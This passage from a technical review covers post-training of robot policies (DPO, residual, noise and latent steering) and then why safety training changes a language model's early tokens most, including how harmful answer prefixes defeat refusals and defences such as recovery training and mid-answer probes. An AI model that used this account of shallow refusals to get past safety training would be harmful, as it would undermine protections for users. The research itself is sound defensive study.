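| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

DPO alone raised the score by 0.15, and imitation alone raised it by 0.55. Limited sampling could explain the gap, because imitation can use human paths that the model would never sample, while DPO's preferred trajectory is always one of 12 that the model sampled. But Gemini was also a weak judge, since the trajectories it chose scored 7.30 on average, barely above the 7.23 of the model's most likely trajectory. DPO helped more after imitation had improved the model, adding another 0.32.

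Xu and colleagues also gave the model Gemini's recommended manoeuvre as an input. This raised the average score of all 12 trajectories from 7.86 to 8.03, nearly as much as DPO did (8.07). Naming the manoeuvre can therefore help both a token model and DIAL's continuous one, although the label here was also a recommendation from Gemini. The two studies' scores aren't comparable because the models had different inputs and test scenes.

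A third format makes sampling less important. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that chooses from a fixed list of whole trajectories, which they made by clustering human drives. Before any DPO, a simulator gives every trajectory on the list a score $S_i$ for safety, comfort and progress. Training then pulls the policy towards

$$p_i \propto \text{Sim}_i^{\,w_1}\, S_i^{\,w_2}$$

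where $\text{Sim}_i$ measures similarity to the human path and the exponents set the balance. A trajectory with a simulator score of zero gets a target of zero, however human it looks. The policy doesn't have to stumble on a good option, because training grades them all. In return, it can never drive a path that the list leaves out.

The DPO stage then pairs the best sampled trajectory with an unsafe one that lies close to it or to the human path. Shang and colleagues argue that pairing the best with the worst makes the comparisons too simple to be useful. DIAL spreads its samples apart while DriveDPO picks neighbours, but both are meant to produce pairs with differences in quality that matter. Two paths half a metre apart make a useful pair if one of them leaves the road. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that preference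 tuning may gain little when the compared trajectories involve no real trade-off.

### Adding a correction to each command

A residual policy leaves the original policy frozen and trains a small second network to adjust its commands:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, \Delta a$$

The small network learns the correction $\Delta a$ through reinforcement learning, and $\lambda$ keeps the correction small. This method suits errors such as a gripper closing a centimetre too early, but is poorly suited to redirecting a grasp from the cheese to butter 30 cm away.

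The correction comes after decoding, so it works whether the base policy emits tokens, bins or continuous values. It can also produce commands that fall between two bins, or that no sequence of learned tokens decodes to. Unlike the other methods in this section, it therefore extends the output format.

The difficulty is exploration. The robot policy π0 outputs chunks of 50 commands with 32 numbers each, and random changes to those 1,600 numbers mostly make the arm shake. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues found in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that ResiP, a residual method, barely improved π0 on two simulated tasks.

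### Choosing the random input

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead proposed a noise-steering method called DSRL. The policy normally draws its starting noise $w$ from a bell curve, but DSRL trains a small network to choose it. DSRL freezes the policy and makes its sampling deterministic, so the same $w$ in the same situation always gives the same motion.

If negative noise makes a robot pass an obstacle on the left and positive noise on the right, the network only has to learn the sign. In general, if each $w$ leads to a different motion $a$, choosing $w$ from a new distribution $q$ changes the probability of that motion by the factor

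$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p(a)} = \frac{q(w)}{\mathcal{N}(w)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the original bell curve. In practice, many values of $w$ can lead to almost the same motion. One version of DSRL exploits this by training a critic on motions and then using it to estimate the value of noise that the robot has never tried. On one simulated task this halved the experience needed.

DSRL raised a physical arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 to 9 out of 10 after about 40 practice episodes, starting from a policy trained on 10 demonstrations. Applied to π0, it raised success at switching on a toaster from 5 to 18 out of 20, and at putting a spoon on a plate from 15 to 19 out of 20. On simulated benchmarks, DSRL needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than earlier methods, including DPPO.

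Noise steering can even make a policy succeed at a task it always failed. On the OGBench benchmark, a frozen policy scored 0 out of 100 at rearranging a scene of several objects, and DSRL raised this to 88 using only the policy's original training data. But on a giant maze and a 3-by-3 puzzle, the score stayed at 0 with DSRL. Other methods trained on the same data reached 27 and 16 on these tasks, so the data contained useful information that steering the frozen policy couldn't use.

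A confident policy is also harder to steer. If a car's steering angle is 1° times $w$, a 10° turn requires $w = 10$, and a draw from the bell curve exceeds 10 only about once in $10^{23}$ draws. DSRL can set $w$ to 10 directly, but it has to find that value first, and the policy never processed such an input in training.

### Changing a compact internal code

Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, intervene earlier, before the policy generates a motion. Their method, ZPRL, trains an encoder to compress the policy's features for the current scene into a short code $z$, usually of 8 to 32 numbers, and a decoder to rebuild from $z$ what the action head needs. Imitation error keeps the useful information in the code, and a penalty discourages the rest. With all of this frozen, reinforcement learning trains a small network that shifts the code:

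$$\tilde z = z + \lambda\, \Delta z$$

One shift influences the whole chunk, and the frozen head still produces the motion, so exploration tends to look like variations of demonstrated behaviour.

On eight simulated tasks, Yu and colleagues compared ZPRL with two methods that tune all the weights (DPPO and ReinFlow), a residual method (Policy Decorator) and DSRL. ZPRL was among the fastest methods to improve on most of the tasks. Policy Decorator reached similar final success rates but generally needed more practice. DSRL roughly matched the other effective methods on one benchmark but improved only modestly on MetaWorld.

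Residuals did better in the MetaWorld tasks than in the π0 experiments, possibly because a MetaWorld chunk has only eight numbers. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which studies tuning when the policy responds with a delay, again found that noise steering was much faster than residuals.

More detailed tests used a simulated task called Square, on which the base policy succeeded about 40% of the time.

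| Method on Square | Practice steps to reach 90% success (millions) | Final success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual on 40 action numbers | 1.68 | 92 |
| ZPRL, 4-number code | Never | 68 |
| ZPRL, 16-number code | 1.16 | 98 |
| ZPRL, 64-number code | 1.29 | 94 |
| ZPRL, 128-number code | 1.90 | 91 |

Learning was faster with the 64-number code than with the residual, which has only 40 numbers, so compactness alone doesn't explain the advantage. Shifting the original, uncompressed scene features worked worse, which suggests that the choice of information in the code matters too. Raising $\lambda$, which controls the size of the shift, from 0.2 to 0.5 cut final success from 98% to 74%, probably because the altered codes no longer resembled anything the frozen decoder had learned to handle.

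ZPRL's motions were also smoother. In a separate evaluation on Square, its average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 19.7 m/s³, compared with 32.3 m/s³ for the residual. ZPRL succeeded 98.7% of the time and the residual 90.7%. Strong smoothing during training reduced the residual's jerk to 19.2 m/s³ but lowered its success rate to 73.3%.

On four tasks with physical robots, ZPRL raised the success rate by 33.7 percentage points on average. In the hardest task, putting banknotes into a wallet, the success rate rose from 20% to 77.5% in a single training run. Yu and colleagues say the method isn't meant to add behaviour the policy lacks. If the policy can't flatten a bent banknote, someone has to demonstrate flattening and retrain the base policy first.

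### Pushing along learned directions

The butter example comes from *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them in the Right Direction* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated kitchen, the researchers told a policy called π0.5 to pick up the butter at the front and ran it from 32 random seeds. It took another object all 32 times. With flow reversal steering (FRS), which works backwards from a desired motion to the noise that should produce it, the policy still took another object 30 times. With the paper's own method, it picked up the right butter 26 times.

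That method, Contrastive Direction Steering, adds vectors to the action head's internal representation at every denoising step:

1. Training starts with 64 vectors and measures how each one changes the predicted motion in many recorded scenes.
2. It adjusts the vectors until each has a similar effect in every scene and different vectors have different effects. This needs no rewards or labels.
3. The researchers then measure which way each vector moves the gripper.
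4. When the robot runs, a person or a vision-language model supplies a target position, and two gradient steps set the strength of each vector.

Noise steering works poorly here because the policy produces nearly the same motion from different starting noise. In π0.5, a unit change in the starting noise changes the action chunk by only about 0.001 per dimension on average, because each denoising step moves most samples back towards the same typical motion. By contrast, a change made near the end of denoising has almost its full effect.

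For 205 recorded failures, Gökmen and colleagues estimated the chance that random noise would bring the gripper within 2 cm of the target, and the median was about $10^{-22}$. But suitable noise exists, because an optimiser that adjusted the noise could find it. On 83 calls where the learned directions had already reached the target, the optimiser reached it in 16% of calls after 20 steps, 93% after 50 and 100% after 100.

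When the robot carried out whole tasks, this noise search succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the unaided policy and 19.9% for learned directions. But the search took 9.8 seconds per chunk, while the directions took 0.5. The obstacle was therefore the time needed to find the right noise, since neither the network nor the output format ruled out the motion. Gökmen and colleagues didn't test DSRL, which learns to choose noise from repeated practice and might avoid some of that search time.

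On a physical arm, the policy alone scored 32%, FRS 45% and learned directions 79%, counting partial successes as half. One of the researchers graded the trials knowing which method had run. Steering also did harm where the policy was already right, lowering success from 96.4% to 84.1% on a simulated benchmark that changed only the wording of the instructions.

Gökmen and colleagues also prove that steering multiplies the probability of each motion by a finite factor, so a set of motions with zero probability stays at zero. They conclude that steering can't produce new motions. The proof is correct but sets little practical limit, because a smooth flow that starts from bell-curve noise normally gives every chunk some probability density, however small. The method's training limits steering more tightly by penalising directions that lead away from demonstrated motions. The method also steers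 only the gripper's position, so the frozen policy must still perform the grasp.

### Missing data, weak exploration or the wrong format?

These failures may have little to do with output formats. Of the four models that stayed below the human score, two emit action tokens and a third uses a discrete version of flow matching, although Lu and colleagues present the lack of variety as a problem of continuous-action policies. All four models were trained on one path per scene.

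A small experiment by Gökmen and colleagues also suggests that the training data limits what noise search can correct. They trained a two-dimensional policy on demonstrations that always went to the nearer of two objects, whatever the instruction said, and then asked for the farther one. A 1,000-step search over the noise reached the target in 89.7% of 300 calls, but the median solution used noise so extreme that its probability was about $6 \times 10^{-30}$ under the normal distribution. A search confined to plausible noise succeeded only 7% of the time. With the same format but more widely scattered demonstrations, noise search succeeded 100% of the time.

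The number and quality of demonstrations matter more in some cases than in others. On Square, cutting ZPRL's demonstrations from 100 to 25 more than doubled the practice needed to reach 90% success and lowered the final rate from 98% to 86%. On a door-opening task, using fewer demonstrations made little difference, possibly because a single trained policy had generated them all and they were much alike. Demonstrations by inexperienced operators slowed DSRL at first but didn't lower its final performance.

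Policy-agnostic reinforcement learning offers another argument against blaming the output format. These methods sample several actions from the policy, rank them with a critic, and train the policy to imitate the best one using its original loss. They don't need log probabilities, so they can work with token, Gaussian and diffusion action heads. If they improve policies with all three, none of these heads makes correction impossible.

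Later tuning could still improve some heads much more than others. Lu and colleagues tuned their four comparison models with similar reinforcement learning. The two token models gained 0.04 and 0.15, discrete flow gained 0.09 and diffusion gained 0.32, compared with 0.52 for DIAL. These models also differed in architecture and initial weights, so the ranking is weak evidence about the formats themselves.

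Ranking samples doesn't solve the exploration problem either. The two-dimensional policy reached the farther object in 0.3% of calls. If every call had that chance of success, the best of 1,024 samples would succeed about 95% of the time. It succeeded only 3% of the time, so in most calls the chance was close to zero and the critic would have had no good sample to pick.

On this evidence, narrow training data is the most likely cause of most of these failures, and the output format mainly affects how tuning can search for a correction. With a fixed list of options, training can score every one. A token model provides the log probabilities that DPO needs. A diffusion head has random inputs that tuning can steer, which a regression head lacks. None of these studies changed the output format while keeping the data, network and tuning method the same, so they don't show how much a different format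 would have helped.

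## Why does post-training change a language model's early tokens most?

Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It often changes the model's probabilities much more in the first few words of an answer than later on. For example, a chatbot may reliably decline a dangerous request in its first sentence, yet be unlikely to stop halfway through a harmful answer. Anyone who wants to correct what a model does later in an answer needs to know whether the left-to-right format causes this difference.

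To measure the change at each position, researchers give the tuned model and its base model (the model before post-training) the same prompt and the same partial answer. They then compare the two models' probabilities for the next token, usually with the KL divergence:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

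The average is over prompts $x$ and answers $y$. Suppose the base model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 2% of the time and the tuned model does 90% of the time. If all other openings count as one alternative, the divergence is 3.2. After "Sorry, I", the base model might continue with "can't" 90% of the time and the tuned model 95%, which gives a divergence of only 0.02.

If the answers are sampled from the tuned model, the values of $D_t$ add up to the divergence for whole outputs, by the chain rule. When the base model is also the reference model, these values show how the KL penalty is divided among positions. But a tuned model mostly refuses dangerous requests, so its own answers can't show whether it would stop partway through a harmful answer. Researchers therefore also measure $D_t$ on harmful text.

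In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025, first released in 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 and Gemma models and found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. They called this pattern "shallow safety alignment" and linked it to several weaknesses, including the loss of safe behaviour after harmless further training.

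*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B responding to harmful requests. It was about 1.8 at the first positions and about 0.5 at late ones, so post-training had changed the later tokens too, but much less.

### When the rest of the answer is predictable

In June 2026, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A base model that has written "Sorry, I can't" can usually finish the refusal without further training, so the remaining words teach it little. Their theorem assumes an extreme form of this. For every answer in the training data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any $\epsilon$ above zero, there is a position $t_c$ after which

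$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

In other words, the base model becomes almost certain of each next token. The assumption is only useful if $t_c$ comes early in the answer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let $p$ be the vector of next-token probabilities and $A$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the scores. For a softmax, $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so $\|A\|^2 \le \mathrm{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$.
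2. The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the scores change by at most $C$ per unit change in the weights, the probabilities change by less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are both sums with one term, $\nabla p / p$, for each token. Apart from a common factor in DPO, each late token therefore contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$.
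4. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the late probabilities by at most about $\eta\, C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\|\nabla L\|$, where $L$ is the loss.
5. The late tokens are still predictable after that step, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, so the argument applies again to the next one.

After $K$ steps, the late probabilities are still within a chosen distance $\varepsilon_2$ of the base model's, provided that

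$$\eta K G \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the starting value of $\epsilon$, $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and $\alpha$ depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The left side limits how far the weights can move in total, so longer training requires smaller steps. The theorem shows that a limited change in the weights barely affects predictions that were already confident. Lyu and colleagues assume that early tokens change a lot, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

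To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. They argue that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing, and call it a "soft" version of the assumption.

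At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is uninformative, because $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1 and $\|A\|$ is always less than 1. The push on a token's own score is $1-p$, so a late token with 50% probability still gets about half the push of an opening token with 2% probability. There are also far more late tokens than early ones.

The conclusion may still hold for a different reason. If a fraction $q_i$ of the training answers continue with token $i$ after the same text, the average push on its score in supervised fine-tuning is

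$$q_i - p_i$$

If 90% of training answers open with "Sorry" and the base model opens with it 2% of the time, the average push toward "Sorry" is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. If the training answers later split evenly between "help" and "assist", and the base model does too, the average push is zero. Late tokens can therefore stay unchanged even when the model spreads its probability over several options, as long as those probabilities match the frequencies in the data. At the start of DPO, the same averaging applies separately to the preferred and rejected answers.

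### Is it the position or the content?

Bach and colleagues proposed another cause in November 2025. They argue that the training signal weakens with position itself, for two reasons. First, later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilute their gradients in the attention layers. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

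This account is less precise than the theorem. Bach and colleagues define the gradient's size at each position but don't report measuring it in their main text. A transformer uses the same weights and the same number of layers at every position, so early tokens have no parameters of their own. Later terms of the loss also send gradients to the features computed at early positions, but those gradients adjust the features to better predict later tokens, which needn't change the early predictions.

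As further evidence, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. They take these tokens as a sign of unfinished training, but wherever the two models' probabilities differ, the base model must favour some tokens, because each model's probabilities add up to one. They also compared Llama 3.1's base model with the tuned version of Llama 3, so some differences may not come from safety training.

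Young (2026) gives a third explanation in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* If $H$ is the harm done by the finished answer, the gradient at position $t$ is a covariance:

$$g_t = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid x, y_{\le t}],\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The gradient of the expected harm is zero at any position where the choice of token no longer affects that harm. Suppose a model refuses half the time, its refusals are harmless, and every other answer has a harm of 1. Raising the log odds of refusing at the first token lowers the expected harm at a rate of 0.25. At every later token the rate is zero, because the first token has already determined whether the model refuses.

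| Account | Why late tokens learn little | When they should learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Gradients weaken with position | When the loss makes up for position |
| Lyu and colleagues | The base model already predicts them | When the training text takes an unexpected turn |
| Young | The harm is already decided | When the outcome is still open |

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ from the earlier discussion of the KL penalty helps to separate a real fault from a harmless pattern. Written one token at a time, it is

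$$\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = e^{(V_t - V_{t-1})/\beta}, \qquad V_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

Here $V_t$ is the value of the partial answer up to token $t$. If a refusal earns the same reward however it continues, its value stays constant after the opening, so the ideal policy leaves the rest of the refusal unchanged. Preference fine-tuning should then produce a shallow change.

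For a harmful answer, by contrast, if the reference model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off partway, and breaking off earns 1 more reward than carrying on, the ideal policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 raises that chance to about 96%, as in the earlier example. A tuned model that almost never breaks off is far from this ideal. But if the reward treats an answer with any harmful text in it as a complete failure, breaking off earns no extra reward, and the ideal policy does not make it more likely. How people score partial harm can therefore determine how far into an answer the change should extend.

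### Teaching a model to turn back

Safety training usually pairs a dangerous request with an answer that declines at once, so the training data contains few answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues found that adding such examples, which extends safety training beyond the first few tokens, makes models more robust.

Lyu and colleagues compared this with training on recoveries anywhere in an answer, focusing on cases where the model was most likely to continue. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat with supervised fine-tuning and tested how often it failed to recover from 50 tokens of harmful text.

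| Training examples | Failures when the harm comes first (%) | Failures when it comes later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery near the start | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery anywhere | 11.0 | 3.4 |

Both kinds of recovery training used a left-to-right model and an ordinary token loss. Training can evidently change late tokens when the training text takes an unexpected turn, which supports Lyu and colleagues' explanation over one based on position alone. It also fits Young's explanation if breaking off a harmful response still reduces the harm. The results were similar for two newer models, although the broader training was somewhat worse for Gemma 2 9B when the harm came first.

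Introducing preference data in stages can also help training change later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared this kind of curriculum with standard DPO by measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Even standard DPO affected tokens well past the opening. Its average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 across three models, compared with 9.0 for the curriculum.

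Bach and colleagues trained models to give the base model's preferred tokens lower scores in harmful contexts, and to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the tuned and base models. In tests where an answer had started badly, the failure rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than one point in all four models tested. These results don't confirm that gradients weaken with position, because the method also gives the model new information about what to avoid.

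Other methods are meant to preserve safe behaviour at every position. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, such as "cannot", whose average probability across whole refusals rose most during safety training. Raising these tokens' scores at every step reduced the base Qwen2.5 7B model's rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Their method, PACT, keeps the relative probabilities of such tokens close to the safety-trained model's throughout an answer during fine-tuning for another task. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) have the model assess the request and its own answer so far whenever necessary, which adds less than 20% overhead.

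### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Chat models read a short marker that opens their turn, and safety training repeatedly places refusals straight after it. Zhang and colleagues insert this marker again partway through an answer, in one of two ways:

- **Rethinking.** At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the system copies the answer so far, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues.
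- **Linear probe.** The system adds the marker and reads the model's internal features at that point, without generating any text. A simple classifier, trained on 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations, decides whether to stop.

When given the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of requests. A version trained to recover from such openings refused in 47% to 61% of cases, and the linear probe stopped nearly all of the harmful answers. Across the models tested, the probe stopped close to 100% of harmful answers of up to 2,500 tokens, and it rarely stopped answers to harmless questions.

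The rethinking version depended more on the original safety training. It raised the refusal rate above 95% for most of the well-trained models, but it did worse on a DeepSeek model for which the probe still worked.

The classifier identified harmful answers with over 99.5% accuracy when it read the features at the inserted marker, and was consistently less accurate at the last ordinary token. The network's features can therefore indicate harm late in an answer even when its next-token probabilities don't. However, Zhang and colleagues haven't extended the trained change further into the answer. Rethinking recreates the start of an answer, where the change is already strong, and the classifier works more like a filter built from the model's own features.

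### How diffusion models choose what to write first

Diffusion language models don't have to start with the opening words. At every step they predict a token for each masked position, and a rule called a sampler decides which predictions to keep. Hou and Kwok (2026) describe three common rules in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*:

- Confidence picks the position whose most likely token has the highest probability.
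- Margin picks the one with the largest gap between its two most likely tokens.
- Entropy picks the one whose probabilities are least spread out.

Suppose one position has two candidate tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another has a leading candidate at 55% and 45 others at 1% each. Selecting by confidence or entropy gives the first position, while selecting by margin gives the second.

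In practice, the order is often close to left to right. Hou and Kwok used the confidence rule on programming problems, where the models filled one block of 32 positions at a time. In LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, 70% of choices within a block fell within two places of strict left-to-right order. In SDAR, which started as a left-to-right model, the figure was 75%. Forcing strict left-to-right order raised SDAR's score by 1.9 points over its best flexible sampler but lowered LLaDA's by 4.2 points.

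*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) offers a reason for this tendency. The prediction for a distant position averages over all the words that could come in between, so it is usually less certain than the prediction next to the prompt. In the paper's simplified model, the top token's probability is at most about 70% next to the prompt and 53% one place further on, and the limit then falls towards 32%. In LLaDA itself, certainty dropped quickly over the first 15 positions but rose again near the end, where the model predicted that the text would stop.

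### Free order and reinforcement learning

In *The Flexibility Trap* (January 2026), Ni, Wang and colleagues tested how the order in which a model generates tokens affects its chance of producing the correct answers that reinforcement learning needs. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for every $k$. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time scores 10% at $k=1$ but over 99.9% at $k=100$, so with 100 samples reinforcement learning has correct answers to learn from on almost every problem.

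Ni and colleagues compared the confidence rule with strict left-to-right order in three diffusion models, on two sets of math problems and two sets of programming problems. With one sample per problem, the confidence rule often did as well or better, but left-to-right order improved faster as the number of samples grew. With 1,024 samples per problem on HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only with the confidence rule. The researchers also varied the size of the blocks within which the model could choose its order, and larger blocks gave lower scores with 8, 32 and 128 samples.

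They attribute this to words such as "therefore" and "since", which can send the reasoning in different directions. Under the confidence rule, the model tends to fill in the easier words around these uncertain ones first. By then, the surrounding text largely determines which connecting word fits. The average entropy over all tokens was similar in both orders, but at these connecting words it was much lower in free order.

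Free order need not cause this, since by the chain rule a model with consistent predictions would give the same distribution of answers in any order. The difference must come from inconsistent predictions or from the sampling settings. Ni and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely at every step and can favour different answers in different orders. They also tested one kind of free order, easiest first. They note that flexible order has helped with puzzles such as sudoku.

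They propose JustGRPO, a training method that uses left-to-right order and scores each sampled answer against others for the same question. The trained model can still fill positions in any order. They compared JustGRPO with three reinforcement learning methods designed for generation in any order, using matched settings and LLaDA as the starting model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

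| Test | d1 | ESPO | SPG | JustGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 83.8 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 39.2 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 45.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | – | 42.1 | – | 49.4 |
| MBPP (code) | – | 44.6 | – | 52.4 |

All four models generated their test answers in free order within blocks of 32, so what the model learned from JustGRPO's left-to-right training carried over to free order. In left-to-right order, the probability of an answer is a simple product, but in free order it is a sum over every order in which the model could have filled the positions. The other methods have to approximate that sum, so their lower scores could come from errors in the approximation as well as from weaker exploration.

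A learned order might do better than either. LLaDOU, which adds a module that chooses the next position, scored a reported 59.1% on HumanEval, although its training wasn't matched to JustGRPO's. Ni and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against the easiest-first rule than against flexible order in general.

### Can a diffusion model change its mind?

Standard samplers for diffusion language models never change a token once they have filled it in, even while other parts of the answer are still masked. Liao and Li examined the consequences in *The Answer Is Not the State* (November 2026). They divided each response into spaces for evidence, reasoning and the answer, and let three models fill the last two over 32 steps. They added the evidence at step 20. At step 24 they either changed nothing, masked the answer again, or masked both the answer and the reasoning.

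The models answered 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining facts. Given correct evidence, they got 41.3% right without any masking, 55.6% when they could redo only the answer, and 96.7% when they could also redo the reasoning. When they could redo both but had no useful evidence, they got only 33.6% right, so having another chance to write doesn't explain the improvement.

The old reasoning had kept the answer from changing. To confirm this, Liao and Li replaced it with reasoning that the same model had written from the opposite evidence. Accuracy with correct evidence fell from 70.4% to 54.0%, even though that evidence was still present. When they shuffled the tokens of this replacement reasoning, it shifted the answer towards the false evidence much less.

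The effect varied between models without answer options. Liao and Li also tried restarting with the evidence in the prompt on 100 new questions with short written answers. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with correct evidence.

| Model | Redo the answer | Redo the answer and reasoning | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 54 | 57 |
| iLLaDA | 4 | 67 | 70 |

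Dream could use the new evidence without redoing its reasoning, so early commitment isn't equally strong in every diffusion model. Redoing only part of the reasoning didn't work well. In a smaller multiple-choice test, redoing the most influential 75% of the tokens gave 70% accuracy, compared with 99% for redoing all of them.

A full reset also has drawbacks. In an arithmetic task, Dream got 64% right when correct evidence arrived early, but only 38% after a reset, which discarded useful work. A reset also makes the model follow whatever evidence is present. When Liao and Li supplied false evidence for the multiple-choice questions, the models chose the false answer 90% of the time.

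### Order, data and early commitment

Left-to-right generation largely explains why post-training changes early tokens most. A model that writes in this order chooses between refusing and complying in its opening words. Refusals usually differ from harmful answers from the first word on, and the DPO loss cancels only the opening tokens that two answers share, so that choice stays in the loss. Root-token training showed how much a single early token can control. But left-to-right generation doesn't prevent changes to later tokens, since models that generate this way learned to recover late in an answer when their training data included recoveries.

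The training data therefore seems to be the main reason safety-trained models rarely recover after starting a harmful answer. Ordinary refusals contain no examples of recovery, and most of their later words match what the base model would have written anyway. Preference pairs may have a similar limit if most of the difference between the better and worse answers appears early. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Shallow Preference Signals* and ask whether models might align even better if developers truncated the training answers.

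Early commitment can arise whenever a model builds on text that it can't revise, even if it doesn't write from left to right. In a diffusion model, the tokens that matter most may be the first ones filled in, wherever they appear in the answer. Being able to fill positions in any order doesn't remove the problem, and filling the easiest ones first can make it worse. Some newer diffusion models, such as LLaDA2.1-Mini, address the problem more directly by replacing tokens they have already written.

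Measuring $D_t$ in a diffusion model by generation step as well as by position would help separate these causes. If early commitment matters most, preference fine-tuning should mainly change the tokens the model fills in first. If the content of the training answers matters most, it should mainly change the opening words, even when the model fills them in last.

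## What does the tokenizer make hard to train?

Developers usually choose a language model's tokenizer before pretraining and keep it from then on. The tokenizer determines how much of an answer the model has to choose in one step and which pieces of text share a token, and preference fine-tuning usually changes neither.

### One string, several token spellings

Most language models use subword tokenization, which gives common words a token of their own and splits rarer ones into pieces. The usual method is byte pair encoding, which FAST also uses to compress robot motions. It starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens.

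The tokenizer encodes a string as one token sequence, called the canonical spelling, but other sequences can decode to the same string. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which could be one token, the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. A string of $n$ characters has up to $2^{n-1}$ spellings, because each gap between characters may or may not be a break, so "revolution" has at most 512.

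Strictly, the probability of a word is a sum over all its spellings in tokens, just as the probability of a semantic action is a sum over all the ways to express it. But Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that models are very unlikely to write non-canonical spellings. One term therefore dominates the sum, and DPO should lose little by scoring only the canonical spelling.

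Some tokenizers can't express certain text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) reports that the tokenizer of T5, a model from 2020, can't represent curly braces. Preference fine-tuning therefore can't get a T5 model to write correct code in a language that needs them. A tokenizer that includes all 256 possible bytes can spell any character, so it doesn't exclude any output, unlike the learned action tokenizers described earlier.

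### From 299 to 300

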